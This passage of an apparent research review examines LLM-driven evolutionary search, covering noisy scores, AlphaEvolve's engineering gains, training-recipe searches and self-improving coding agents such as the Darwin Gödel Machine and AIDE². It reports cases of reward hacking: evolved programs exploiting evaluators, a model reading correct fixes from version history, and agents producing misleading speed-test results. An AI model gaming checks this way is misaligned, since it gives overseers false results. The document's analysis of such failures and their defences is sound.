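Noise in the scores can hinder a search, although it doesn't spread through an archive as an exploit does, because a child program doesn't inherit its parent's lucky score. Hill Sampling, for example, never retests its current best program, so a lucky score stays in place until another program matches it. This is harmless in the mathematical problems that Beck and colleagues studied, because their programs use randomness to look for an object, and a packing found by luck is still valid. If the score were an estimate of speed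 or accuracy, one lucky measurement could keep out better programs for the rest of the search.

### Evolved agents and a majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues measured how noise affects searches for agent scaffolds. The scaffolds were meant to help GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, solve problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and each could call the model up to ten times per question. The searches scored each scaffold on the 30 questions from 2024, asking each one three times. The team then tested the winning scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

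ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling, and an earlier scaffold search called ADAS all produced scaffolds that did worse on the 2025 questions than a simple one written by hand. The handwritten scaffold asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Its accuracy fell by about 5 points from the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions, while the accuracy of the scaffolds from the three searches fell by more than 10.

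Luck explains a good part of the difference. When the team tested the winning scaffolds again on the 2024 questions, ten times each, the scaffolds scored lower than they had when they were selected. Independent sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve also disappeared in the retest.

We can use the team's figures to estimate roughly how much of the drop was luck. They calculate that reducing the typical error to half a point would take more than 60 tests of each question. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of tests, so with three tests the error is about 2.2 points. With that error, the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it was. The majority vote involved no search, so it probably lost 5 points because the 2025 questions were harder. Luck and harder questions therefore account for about 10 points, most of the drop, and there is little sign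 that the searches found anything that worked especially well on the 2024 questions.

### Visible and hidden test cases

Repeating the same tests can't detect overfitting, which is when a program suits the cases used in the search but does worse on others. In an extreme case, the program could contain the answers to the five visible test cases, so it would get a perfect score every time but fail on a sixth case. More often, the search finds settings that happen to suit its examples. A bin-packing rule, for instance, might work well for the item sizes in the samples but badly for those in a real warehouse.

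People usually guard against this by keeping some test cases hidden, as in the contest problems that Xu and colleagues used, so that scores on them never influence the search. But if a user tries 100 finished programs on the same hidden cases and keeps the best, the selection biases that program's score upwards again, and the user needs fresh cases to get an unbiased estimate.

The drawback of setting cases aside is that they can't guide the search. If the user has only 50 expert-checked examples and hides 25, that leaves half as much evidence for choosing between programs.

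A packing of 26 circles is the whole answer, so it needs no hidden test cases, but a rule meant to work for every size has to be tested on many sizes. In their searches for such rules, Georgiev and colleagues got better results when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes.

### What do the remedies cost?

The remedy that takes the least compute is to check validity inside the evaluator. Counting the transactions in a schedule takes almost no time compared with a call to a language model. Oved and colleagues suggest recording how much of the task each candidate completed, which would have made all their re-runs unnecessary.

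Beck and colleagues added checks after they saw programs exploit the evaluator in their problem about sets of whole numbers. The new evaluator rejects duplicates, values that aren't whole numbers, and numbers so large that the computer's arithmetic would give wrong sums. It then recalculates the score itself. ThetaEvolve keeps its evaluator in a file that candidate programs can't change. These measures take little computing time, but people have to think of each fault in advance or find it in earlier results.

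Re-running the winning programs can catch faults that the evaluator missed, provided the second test includes new checks. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only if its score would beat the best valid program found so far in that run, which took about six re-runs per run instead of 200. But the audit comes after the search, so removing an exploit from the results doesn't recover the model calls used to refine it. In three of the transaction runs, every program in the upper part of the archive was an exploit.

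Running the 60 tests per question that Gideoni and colleagues calculated, instead of the usual three, would make each evaluation over 20 times as expensive. They estimate that evaluating one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, so evaluating 50 scaffolds would cost at least $1,000 instead of $50 to $500.

Repeating the tests only for the leading scaffolds takes less compute, and is a version of the staged evaluation that AlphaEvolve uses. Suppose a search tests 50 scaffolds three times on 30 questions, then tests the best ten another ten times. This takes 7,500 answers, half as many as testing all 50 scaffolds ten times. Gideoni and colleagues combined retesting with a selection rule that favours the scaffold most likely to beat all the others in a single test. With these changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well on the 2025 questions as a majority vote of ten.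 Better measurement therefore removed the search's disadvantage but did not give it a clear lead over majority voting, which takes only a few lines of code.

For mathematical results, a proof can replace repeated testing. Google Research argues that any AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can check or a human expert to certify the result. For the kissing number problem, AlphaEvolve found only approximate positions for the spheres, but the total overlap was so small that a short mathematical argument guaranteed that an exact arrangement exists.

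General claims need longer proofs. AlphaProof could handle the proof for a three-dimensional Kakeya construction but not the four-dimensional one, which Georgiev and colleagues had to check by hand. Such work takes expert time, so it makes sense only for the few results people intend to rely on. Even when a computer checks the proof, it confirms only the statement it receives, and a person still has to check that the statement matches the original problem.

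## What has it improved in the making and running of AI models?

In engineering, people can check a program's high score by using the program in practice. Google did this with a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve and measured the effect across all its data centres. Like most of the engineering gains so far, the rule makes computing cheaper without changing AI models' answers. A few newer searches change how a model learns, which can improve the trained model itself.

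### Filling the machines in a data centre

Google's scheduling software, Borg, assigns incoming jobs to machines. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory, and a machine that has run out of one can't use what remains of the other. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite the function that ranks the machines with room for a job. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found the function

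score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*),

where higher scores are better. Subtracting *c* and *m* favours machines with plenty of room. The two ratios add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so they favour machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 2.5 processors and 40 gigabytes free, *c* is 0.8, *m* is 0.2 and the score is −5.25. Sending the job to the second machine would leave half a processor and 32 gigabytes free, a combination that suits few jobs.

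The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning function on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and Google put it into service everywhere. Later measurements agreed with the simulator and showed that the function recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average. This is the best supported of AlphaEvolve's engineering results, because it was confirmed both on new data and in real use. The saving covers everything Google runs, though, and AI is only part of that.

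### How 23 percent becomes 1 percent

A kernel is a low-level routine written for a particular kind of chip. Gemini's training depends on one that multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, so the chip can work on one small piece at a time. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on many details of the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile size and didn't change the multiplication itself, so this result is separate from the 48-multiplication algorithm.

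The evaluator timed the kernel on TPUs, Google's AI chips, using matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users. The search used half of these shapes, and the rest were kept for testing the result. Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than it did with the experts' rule, and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent. The search took days, while engineers had needed months for such work.

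The total gain is much smaller because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. If a share *p* of the time goes to one component, and that component becomes *s* times as fast, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

By Amdahl's law, the share of the total time saved is *p* × (1 − 1/*s*), where *p* is the kernel's share of the total time and *s* is its speedup. Here *s* is 1.23, so 1 − 1/*s* is about 0.187. A total saving of 0.01 implies that *p* is 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3 percent. (If "23 percent" means that the kernel took 23 percent less time, *p* is 4.3 percent.) The 1 percent is rounded, so the true share could be a few points higher or lower.

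By the same formula, another 23 percent speed-up of this kernel would save only about 0.8 percent of the original training time, and a kernel that took no time would save 5.3 percent. A 23 percent speed-up would cut training time by 10 percent only if it applied to code that takes up more than half of that time.

### A chip circuit and attention code

AlphaEvolve rewrote the TPU circuit's description in Verilog, a language for specifying chips, to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it computes. The circuit does arithmetic inside the part of the chip that multiplies matrices, and engineers had already optimised it heavily. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct.

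Software that later turns the description into a physical layout independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area or power saved, and the main benefit they claim is finding the improvement earlier in the design process.

The fourth result concerns attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. AlphaEvolve directly edited the lower-level instructions that a compiler had produced from Google's attention code, although their format is meant for debugging rather than editing. The evaluator timed the edited code and compared its output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then checked that the final version was correct for every possible input.

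The attention kernel became 32 percent faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs became 15 percent faster. Both speedups apply to a finished model that Google runs at large scale on graphics processors. The effect on total running time depends on the share spent on attention, which Novikov and colleagues don't report. If attention took 20 percent of the time, the faster kernel would cut the total by about 5 percent.

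### Results from 2026

AlphaEvolve is now used regularly in TPU design. In their May 2026 review, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, describing a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the next generation of chips. That description hardly fits the removal of a few spare bits, so he may mean a later design. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much faster or smaller the chips became.

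AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding which data to drop from a cache, a small fast memory, when it is full. The search took two days, compared with months of work by people. Without a figure for the rules' performance, it is hard to tell how much computing they save.

Customers report larger gains. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, the type of neural network behind most language models, and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, a software company, made its models of the forces between atoms train and run about four times as fast.

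These cases are very different from Gemini's. By Amdahl's law, to double the total speed, Klarna must have changed code that took up at least half the training time, and for Schrödinger the share must have been at least three quarters. Such large gains probably mean that the original code left much more room for improvement than Google's did. The companies published no details of their starting points, so the figures are weak evidence of what AlphaEvolve could do for a lab that has already tuned its code.

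Some of the 2026 results made models better rather than faster. Changes to DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. A neural network for planning electricity grids went from finding workable solutions in 14 percent of cases to finding them in over 88 percent. Both are specialised models with a clear measure of success, which makes them easier to improve in this way than a general assistant.

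### Spreading experts across processors

Researchers outside Google have worked on similar problems with open-source systems. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues applied OpenEvolve to 11 problems in computer systems research, several of them about running language models. The most striking result was in spreading the parts of a large model across processors, a problem that LEVI and PACEvolve++ later used as a test.

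A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so the processors that hold them fall behind while other processors sit idle. A load balancer makes extra copies of the busy experts and assigns each copy to a processor. It has to run again whenever the traffic changes.

The seed program, published by DeepSeek, places experts one at a time on the least busy processor with room. It took about 540 milliseconds, while an unpublished program from a leading AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's best program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. The search ran for 300 rounds in about five hours and cost less than $10.

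Both fast programs assign experts to processors in a zigzag order. Suppose eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1, and there are four processors. The first four experts go to processors 1 to 4, and the next four go to processors 4 to 1, so every processor has a load of 9. Going from 1 to 4 both times would give loads of 12, 10, 8 and 6. Because the pattern is fixed, each program can place all the experts in one operation instead of looping through them. The lab's program wasn't public, so the Gemini models that wrote the edits are unlikely to have copied it, although the zigzag is a common idea.

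The size of the improvement is less clear. Cheng and colleagues call it fivefold in the text but twofold in their summary of results. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports a program found by ShinkaEvolve that runs in 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times as fast as the lab's. But ShinkaEvolve's combined score for balance and speed, averaged over three runs, was 0.118 with GPT-5 and 0.120 with Gemini 3, below the human design's 0.127, so the 13-fold result may have come from one unusually good run.

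The speed of the balancer also matters less than the balance it achieves. If it runs once a minute, cutting its time from 19.6 to 3.7 milliseconds saves less than 0.03 percent of that minute. A faster balancer could run more often and follow the traffic more closely. But the search didn't improve the balance, and the average processor still had only 66 percent as much work as the busiest one.

Other results from the two papers more directly affect the cost of running models. On Prism, which involves assigning models to shared processors, evolved programs cut costs by about a fifth compared with a published method, though Oved and colleagues later found that independent sampling did just as well. Another program reorders the rows and columns of a table before a language model reads it, so that more of each prompt repeats the one before and the model can reuse earlier computation. It allowed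 about as much reuse as the published method and ran about three times as fast. A search for a better way to compress a model's weights failed. At a similar size, the compressed model was 14.2 percent worse by a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

### Evolving a training recipe

Searches for a better model have to train a model to score each candidate, so they can test far fewer. In *EvoTrainer*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve the recipe for a model's reinforcement learning. The agent copies the current recipe and changes part of it, such as the rewards or the selection of training examples, then studies the results and recommends which version to keep. People set up the project, approve each training run and confirm the choice.

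This is evolutionary search in the broad sense, although the agent judges a version by much more than its score. Across its experiments, EvoTrainer kept 33 versions and recorded another 20 as failures. The table compares its final recipes with the best ones the same team had developed by hand, using the same data and code. AutoResearch is a simpler agent that judges versions by score alone.

| Task | No reinforcement learning | Human recipe | AutoResearch | EvoTrainer |
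|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software, 4B model | 24.7 | 31.2 | 28.4 | 31.5 |
| Fixing software, 9B model | 30.2 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 73.1 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.5 |
| Contest programming | 46.7 | 50.7 | 45.5 | 51.3 |

EvoTrainer's leads over the human recipe are statistically significant for the 9B model and for mathematics. On the other two tasks, the results are too close to tell apart. Part of the lead in mathematics comes from the final version letting the model run code to do its calculations.

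In the software recipe, for example, EvoTrainer raised the bonus for running tests after editing from 0.1 to 0.15. An earlier recipe gave 0.1 both for this and for searching the files before editing, so an attempt that did only one could tie with an attempt that did only the other. The larger testing bonus separates them. This matters because a model trained with GRPO, the method used here, learns nothing from a task when every attempt at it earns the same reward.

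The agent also caught an exploit. An early version for the 9B model scored 48.8, compared with 38.2 for the final version, because the model was reading the correct fixes from the project's version history. With that history removed, the early version scored 31.0. A search guided only by scores would have kept the early version and built on it.

A complete run used about 400 million agent tokens in addition to the training. Chen and colleagues report that the software experiments still took fewer processor hours than developing the human recipe. But they trained each version only once, so their significance tests don't account for random variation between training runs. The 9B model's lead of 4.4 points amounts to only three or four of the 77 test tasks. The same tasks also seem to have been used to choose between versions, which would make the final score somewhat too high.

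### Searching on a small part of the data

Testing candidates by pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes even more computation. *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta reduced the amount needed. They ran five searches in parallel, each training its candidates on only 2 or 5 percent of the data. When a change helped in one search, the system tested it in the other four and shared the results. Changes that helped in at least two of those four went on to trials with about 10 percent of the data, and only those that passed were tested with all of it.

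For comparison, five ordinary evolutionary searches trained every candidate on all the data. With the same total computation, they could run only 14 rounds each for the language model and 20 for a model that reads text and images, compared with 100 rounds for each search on small parts of the data.

| Model | Search | Candidates trained on all the data | Candidates that passed | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
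| Language | Ordinary | 70 | 0 | 0.92% |
| Language | Small parts first | 39 | 13 | 2.48% |
| Text and images | Ordinary | 100 | 12 | 5.05% |
| Text and images | Small parts first | 61 | 57 | 8.78% |

For the language model, gain means the relative increase in accuracy over seven tests. Candidates needed a gain of 1 percent to pass, and the best one raised accuracy from about 40.3 to 41.3 percent. For the other model, gain means the reduction in prediction error. The ordinary searches had more chances of a lucky result with the full data, so luck is unlikely to explain their lower scores. But the new method both starts small and shares results between searches, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

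These gains in model quality came without an increase in the scale of training. The best change to the language model averages saved copies of its weights from roughly the last fifth of training. Averaging copies is an established technique, and the search mainly found a good way to apply it. Other successful changes adjusted how the model represents the positions of words, or adjusted the optimiser, which is the rule for updating the weights at each training step. The language model has only 185 million weights, so it is not yet known whether the same changes help models of the size that companies sell.

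### Loss functions and other learning rules

Peng and colleagues also evolved the loss function for reinforcement learning, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. In the searches, the best new version appeared to beat GRPO by 32 percent, a difference of about four tasks (15 solved out of 408, compared with about 11). This gain did not carry over to 632 new programming tasks, where a model trained with the best evolved version solved 23.10 percent and one trained with unmodified GRPO solved 23.26 percent, a difference of about one task.

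One reason may be that a learning rule is hard to judge from a short experiment. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), which presents another system for discovering reinforcement learning algorithms, argues that the parts of such an algorithm are closely tied to how training unfolds. A change that helps a small model early in training may therefore do nothing for a larger model, or for the same model later.

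Searches for optimisers and activation functions have had some success on smaller problems. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) combines a few basic operations into new optimisers, in the style of older genetic methods, and reports better results than the widely used Adam on image tasks. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find new activation functions, the simple formulas that a neural network applies to the output of each unit. Starting from ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the search usually rediscovered known functions before it combined them into new ones. Some of the most elaborate functions depend on the whole batch of examples being processed, which could be awkward in practice because the answer to one user's question might change with the other questions in the batch.

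AlphaEvolve has also helped Google monitor its models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, for instance to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve started from a simple probe and tested about 2,500 designs. Both programs the researchers selected used an approach similar to one that people had designed. Noise was a problem here too, and the researchers reduced it by training each design several times from different random starting points. They typically ran a small search first, checked its best designs on data the search hadn't used, and corrected the evaluator before running a large search.

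## Can agents improve themselves by evolutionary search?

Coding agents have improved their own scaffolds by evolutionary search, and many of the gains carry over to new tasks. For progress to speed up, an improved agent would also have to be better at finding the next improvement, and there is much less evidence of that.

When evolutionary search is used to improve a coding agent's scaffold, a new version of the agent can write the next edits. In an ordinary search, finding a better way to pack circles doesn't help the model write its next edit, but a change that helps a coding agent find the right file or test its own code may improve every later edit. A change can also do lasting damage, since an agent that breaks its own editing tool can no longer repair it.

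### Scaffold, search procedure and weights

A "self-improving" system may change its scaffold, the model's weights, or the search procedure that decides which versions to edit and keep. Most leave the weights alone, because training a language model for every candidate would cost far too much. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover do change the weights, but only for the problem they are working on.

Some systems change only the search procedure. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which simulates new searches from records of past ones and uses the simulations to improve its exploration rules, leaving the coding agent unchanged. EvoX evolves its rule for selecting programs alongside the programs themselves. In a comparison by Oved and colleagues at equal token budgets, EvoX scored on average 8 percent above independent sampling, and OpenEvolve, whose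 rule is fixed, scored 6 percent above it. EvoX did at least as well as OpenEvolve on all five tasks. But the two systems differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that evolving the rule helps. Every run also started afresh, so the comparison doesn't show whether a rule evolved on one problem would work on another.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a coding test. Their system starts from one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files, and repeats four steps:

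1. The search draws a parent from an archive of agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well enough. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

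If an agent solves a share *α* of its test tasks and has *n* children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has no children gets a selection weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves 20 percent gets 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the search is then about equally likely to pick either agent. People wrote this rule, and the agents can't change it.

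After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The smaller rise on the full benchmark would be expected if the search had partly selected for luck or for those 50 tasks.

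Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might have tried. The agent gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. The better agents cost more to run than the original, so some of the gain came from spending more on each task.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
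| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

When the starting agent made all the edits, the search still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so self-editing accounts for at most about two fifths of the improvement. The version without an archive is a weak comparison, because it continued from its latest agent even when that agent was worse than the one before. Always editing the best agent is a better test, and the full system beat it by 8 to 10 points. In mathematical problems such as circle packing, by contrast, editing the best program did about as well as anything else. Unlike those programs, an agent also has to do the editing, and a high-scoring agent may be a poor editor.

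The comparisons also gave the full system more money. Its run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a permanent editor and the one without an archive cost $10,000 each. All three ran for 80 rounds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls, and the permanent editor's gains did taper off early. But running that version with the full $22,000 would have been a fairer test of self-editing.

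### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that scores well on programming tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match. Children inherit most of their parent's code, which alone might be expected to produce a closer match. Noise in the scores probably lowered the correlations somewhat.

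Their system therefore scores an agent by the share of tests passed by the agent and all its descendants, pooled together. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests but its three children pass 3 of 10 each, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its three children pass 6 of 10 each. The pooled shares are 15/40 for A and 22/40 for B, so the search is more likely to choose B, even though A itself scored higher. The choice is partly random, which gives agents with few tests a chance.

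The pooled share predicted the success of other descendants better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. When all agents count equally, the advantage is much smaller, with a SWE-bench correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure.

The new system also separates testing from editing. After every test, it decides whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one, rather than giving each new agent a full set of tests. From a starting score of 40 percent and with 800 tests in all, it reached 56.7 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 percent, a difference of only two tasks. On Polyglot, the new system scored 30.5 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 27.1 percent.

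The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the older system. These figures don't include the price of the model calls. Part of the saving comes from starting new work as soon as a processor is free. The results support the new selection rule, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from it.

### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an agent that does research engineering. The system, AIDE², started from a stripped-down version of AIDE, the tree-search agent from the contest comparison. Each candidate agent ran Gemini 3 Flash on three kinds of task: training models, writing algorithms for contest-style problems and improving other agents. It had a fixed dollar budget for each task and access only to public scores. The search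 kept a new version only if its solutions improved the average score on private data.

In one run of about eight days, the search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average from 0.703 to 0.778. Two other full runs accepted two and four rewrites. The hidden scores mattered, since about a quarter of the working rewrites that the search rejected had beaten the current agent on the public scores.

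The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring program and copied its whole history into every prompt. The final agent, AIDE85, divides its work among five strategies, such as cautious edits or aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have done well. Every five steps, it takes the best program and continues it under a different strategy. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history, plus recent error messages if at least 15 percent of its programs have failed. By the end of a run on ALE-Bench, the contest benchmark, its prompts were about one-fiftieth as long as the first agent's.

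The new agent also contains a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, but when the team replayed its later runs, the rule had never changed a choice. The ideas the search rejected included separate island populations, a standard part of evolutionary systems. That fits the finding that short prompts and a good way of revising programs often matter more than an elaborate archive.

The team then tested several versions on benchmarks not used in the search. The number in an agent's name is the round that produced it. The last row shows a commercial agent that the company, Weco AI, had developed over two years.

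| Agent | ALE-Bench | Machine learning contests | Research code | Weather forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| AIDE47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| AIDE85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-designed agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

AIDE85 also wrote fewer programs with misleading test results. In one test, an agent had to speed up low-level neural-network routines that run on graphics processors. The test timed each routine on its own, and the team then put the routine into a program that trains a neural network. There, the speedup mostly disappeared or the routine crashed in 55 percent of cases for the starting agent and 32 percent for AIDE85, although the search had never selected for this improvement.

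### Counting the cost of the search

The ALE-Bench scores come from runs capped at $5 per problem. Xu and colleagues point out that this cap leaves out the eight days of rewriting. When they ran searches with the same model and a $5 cap, refinement from the problem statement scored 1,566, which is 224 points below AIDE85. The budgets slightly favoured refinement, because its cap covered only model calls, while AIDE85's also covered the cost of running its programs.

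AIDE85 is therefore clearly the better agent to use once it exists. Whether the search was worth its cost depends on how many problems the agent is used to solve, as with training a model. Srikanth and colleagues don't report the total cost of the run. If it was $20,000, an invented figure close to the cost of a Darwin Gödel Machine run, the search would add $5 to the cost of each problem when spread over 4,000 problems. At that price, refinement would be far cheaper overall for the ten problems in this test, which cost at most $50 per pass.

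However, using more tokens for refinement doesn't seem to be an easy substitute. Xu and colleagues' FlashEvolve still scored below AIDE85 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three times the usual token budget. A company with thousands of similar problems might well recover the cost of the search.

### What compounding would require

Improvements compound only if a later agent, starting from the same program and spending the same money, finds more improvement than an earlier one. A higher score on programming tasks doesn't show this. The agent's skill at improving programs also has to grow faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find.

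Suppose each version is 10 percent better at finding improvements than the last, but a point of improvement takes 30 percent more work than in the previous round. With a constant budget, each round's gain is then 1.1/1.3, or about 85 percent, of the one before, so progress slows even though the agent keeps getting better at improving itself. If the first round gains 10 points, the total gain cannot exceed 65 points, however long the search runs.

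AIDE²'s eight-day run couldn't test this condition, because the human-designed agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all the rewrites. Accepted versions were edited further but never did the editing themselves. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in an "ignition test", where both AIDE47 and the human-designed agent tried to improve AIDE47, in three runs of 50 rounds each. The average final scores were 0.780 with AIDE47 as the editor and 0.782 with the human-designed agent. AIDE47 seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 rounds instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the team calls the result inconclusive. A third group with the starting agent as editor would have helped show whether evolution had improved AIDE47's editing.

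Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, found clearer evidence that agents can get better at editing. They extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent could also rewrite the instructions for choosing what to change next. They evolved these agents on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The team then froze the editing part and gave it 50 rounds to produce an agent for a new task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

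The evolved editors raised accuracy on the new task by a median of 0.63 over five runs. The median gain was zero both for the original editor and for editors from Darwin Gödel Machine runs that people had adapted to the first two tasks. Moving only the evolved editor to the new task gave 0.62, while moving only the part that solves tasks gave 0.10. The evolved editors had added records of past scores and notes on what had worked, which probably helped them on unfamiliar tasks.

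The size of the gain is misleading, though, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. Fixing the format may account for part of the 0.63. The original editor usually failed to fix it in 50 rounds, so the evolved editors had learned something useful, but it is less clear how much they would help an agent that already works.

A longer experiment suggests that the head start matters less over time. After 200 rounds in which the editors could keep changing, searches that began with evolved agents reached 0.64 and searches that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting agents rewrite more of the process brought no clear advantage on Polyglot, where their score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

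### Other models and other tasks

How well the gains transfer to another model depends heavily on how that model scores with the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0 and 23.0 percent. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini scored only about one point higher than the starting agent when run with either of two Claude models. Those models already scored 32 to 36 percent with the starting agent, which may have left less room for improvement.

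Some gains also carried over between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20.0 to 24.5 percent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested their best agent on 207 new tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. It solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for its starting agent and 39.6 percent for a leading human-designed agent using the same model. That is only one more task than the human-designed agent solved, but about 11 more than the starting agent did.

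### Where the gains levelled off

Most of AIDE²'s progress on new benchmarks came in the first 47 rounds. The next 38 rounds brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench. On the search's own tasks, the original run and both groups in the ignition test ended near 0.78, which may be near this model's limit there with these budgets. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also gained less when it started from a stronger agent. In a run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, ten times as many tests as before, its score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent.

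Evolved scaffolds could add less as models improve. At $20 per run on ALE-Bench, AIDE85 improved the results of all three models tested. Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE85 scored 1,858, above the 1,796 scored by the more expensive Claude Fable 5 with the starting agent. These results slightly overstate AIDE85's advantage, because 48 of the starting agent's 300 runs stopped early when their prompts grew too long. On the machine learning contests, Claude Fable 5 was the strongest of the three models, and AIDE85 made no clear difference to its score.

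## How much does the method add to AI progress?

Better scaffolds, faster kernels and record-setting geometric packings are scored differently, so comparing them with other sources of AI progress requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed one for techniques that improve a model after it has been trained. This unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

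### Improvement measured in training compute

Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p* on a benchmark, and *p*\* with the technique. If a model without the technique would need compute *C*′ to score *p*\*, the gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the technique raises the benchmark score as much as using five times the training compute would.

Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for published cases in which a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. These cases give a lower limit on the gain. They ran no experiments themselves.

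| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About the same |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| An agent that searches a tree of attempts | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
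| Writing 1,000 times as many programs | Over 100 on contest programming | About 1,000 times |

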